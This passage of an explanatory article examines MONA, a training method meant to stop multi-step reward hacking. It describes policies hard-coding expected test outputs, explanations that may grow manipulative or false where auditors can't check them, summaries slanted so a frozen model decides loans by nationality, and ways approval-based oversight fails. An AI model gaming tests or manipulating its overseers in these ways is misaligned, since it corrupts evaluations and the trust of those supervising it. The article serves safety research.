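MONA offers no protection when a single action can earn undeserved approval. In the programming environment, the policy could write good tests and then a program that recognises each test's input and returns the expected output. Lindner says this sometimes happened, and that the team discouraged it by subtracting 0.002 from the reward for each character of code. Ten special cases of 40 characters each would reduce the reward by 0.8, most of what the policy earns for passing every test. The same penalty strengthened the incentive for the trivial-test hack under ordinary RL, because returning a list unchanged takes less code than sorting it.

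Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simple causal model, that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current approval but not later rewards. Byrnes expects the agent's explanations of its proposed actions to become gradually more manipulative, and even false where auditors can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than reinforcing an AI for seizing resources in the real world. Lindner mainly replies that a policy has less room for deception in one step than in ten, so developers should choose steps short enough to evaluate well.

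Many shortcuts in mathematics are this small. A miracle step takes one line, and so does the stock opening sentence that earned full marks from a process reward model. MONA would depend on the grader to reject both, and to judge each step's usefulness as well as its validity. If restating the question scores 0.9 and attempting the hard part scores 0.7, a policy that considers only the next step would keep restating the question.

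### What the overseer can recognise

A MONA policy can learn a surprising action only if the overseer can see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. That move baffled experts at the time but turned out to be brilliant.

The limit is still higher than the overseer's ability, because judging a good idea is often easier than having one. Lindner says he regularly recognises excellent research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. If approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after the action, a perfectly optimised MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert. Filan adds that commentators took move 37 seriously once they had seen it, and proposes training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements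 to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Byrnes, however, thinks the loss of capability could leave a highly advanced AI unable to do anything significant.

MONA improved true performance in the programming environment because the measured reward there was badly flawed. When a program can check whether the real goal was met, as with most mathematics answers, a developer gives up more performance by ignoring results. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised improving monitoring first.

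A developer can also compromise by letting the policy optimise several steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made up for poor-quality approval, until it was long enough for the hack to increase the policy's reward. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the range of horizons that produced good behaviour shrank but didn't disappear. Lindner warns that real overseers make systematic errors, which could do more harm than random ones.

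Looking further ahead doesn't always lead to a higher total reward. Suppose one path yields rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another yields −1, 10 and −100. A policy that considers only the first step picks the first path, which is worth 91 in total. A policy that considers the first two steps picks the second path, because 9 is more than −9, and ends up with −91. Because such cases exist, the researchers could not prove that short-sighted training always prevents reward hacks that take many steps.

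### When results leak into the approval

The approval must not depend on what the action leads to. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of Gemini make the loan decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The policy learned to slant its summaries to make the frozen model decide by nationality, although training still optimized each step only for its immediate reward.

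This rules out some of the most popular process rewards. *MONA* cites Math-Shepherd among the methods that must not be used to give approval, because Math-Shepherd scores each step by how often continuations sampled from that step reach the right answer.

An overseer who predicts results without observing them can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice that slanted summaries lead to high rewards and bid accordingly, without saying why. Filan discusses a similar objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, that people approve of an action by imagining where it leads and can be fooled by what they imagine. Approval fails only when the overseer foresees the high reward but doesn't understand that the method is bad. Lindner accepts this but thinks it will seldom happen. Approval is safest, but also most restrictive, when overseers ask only whether the action would help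 them finish the task themselves.

A developer would probably have to train a model to give the approval, since people can't judge every step. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best policy never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The second classifier also needs examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for hacks nobody has identified.
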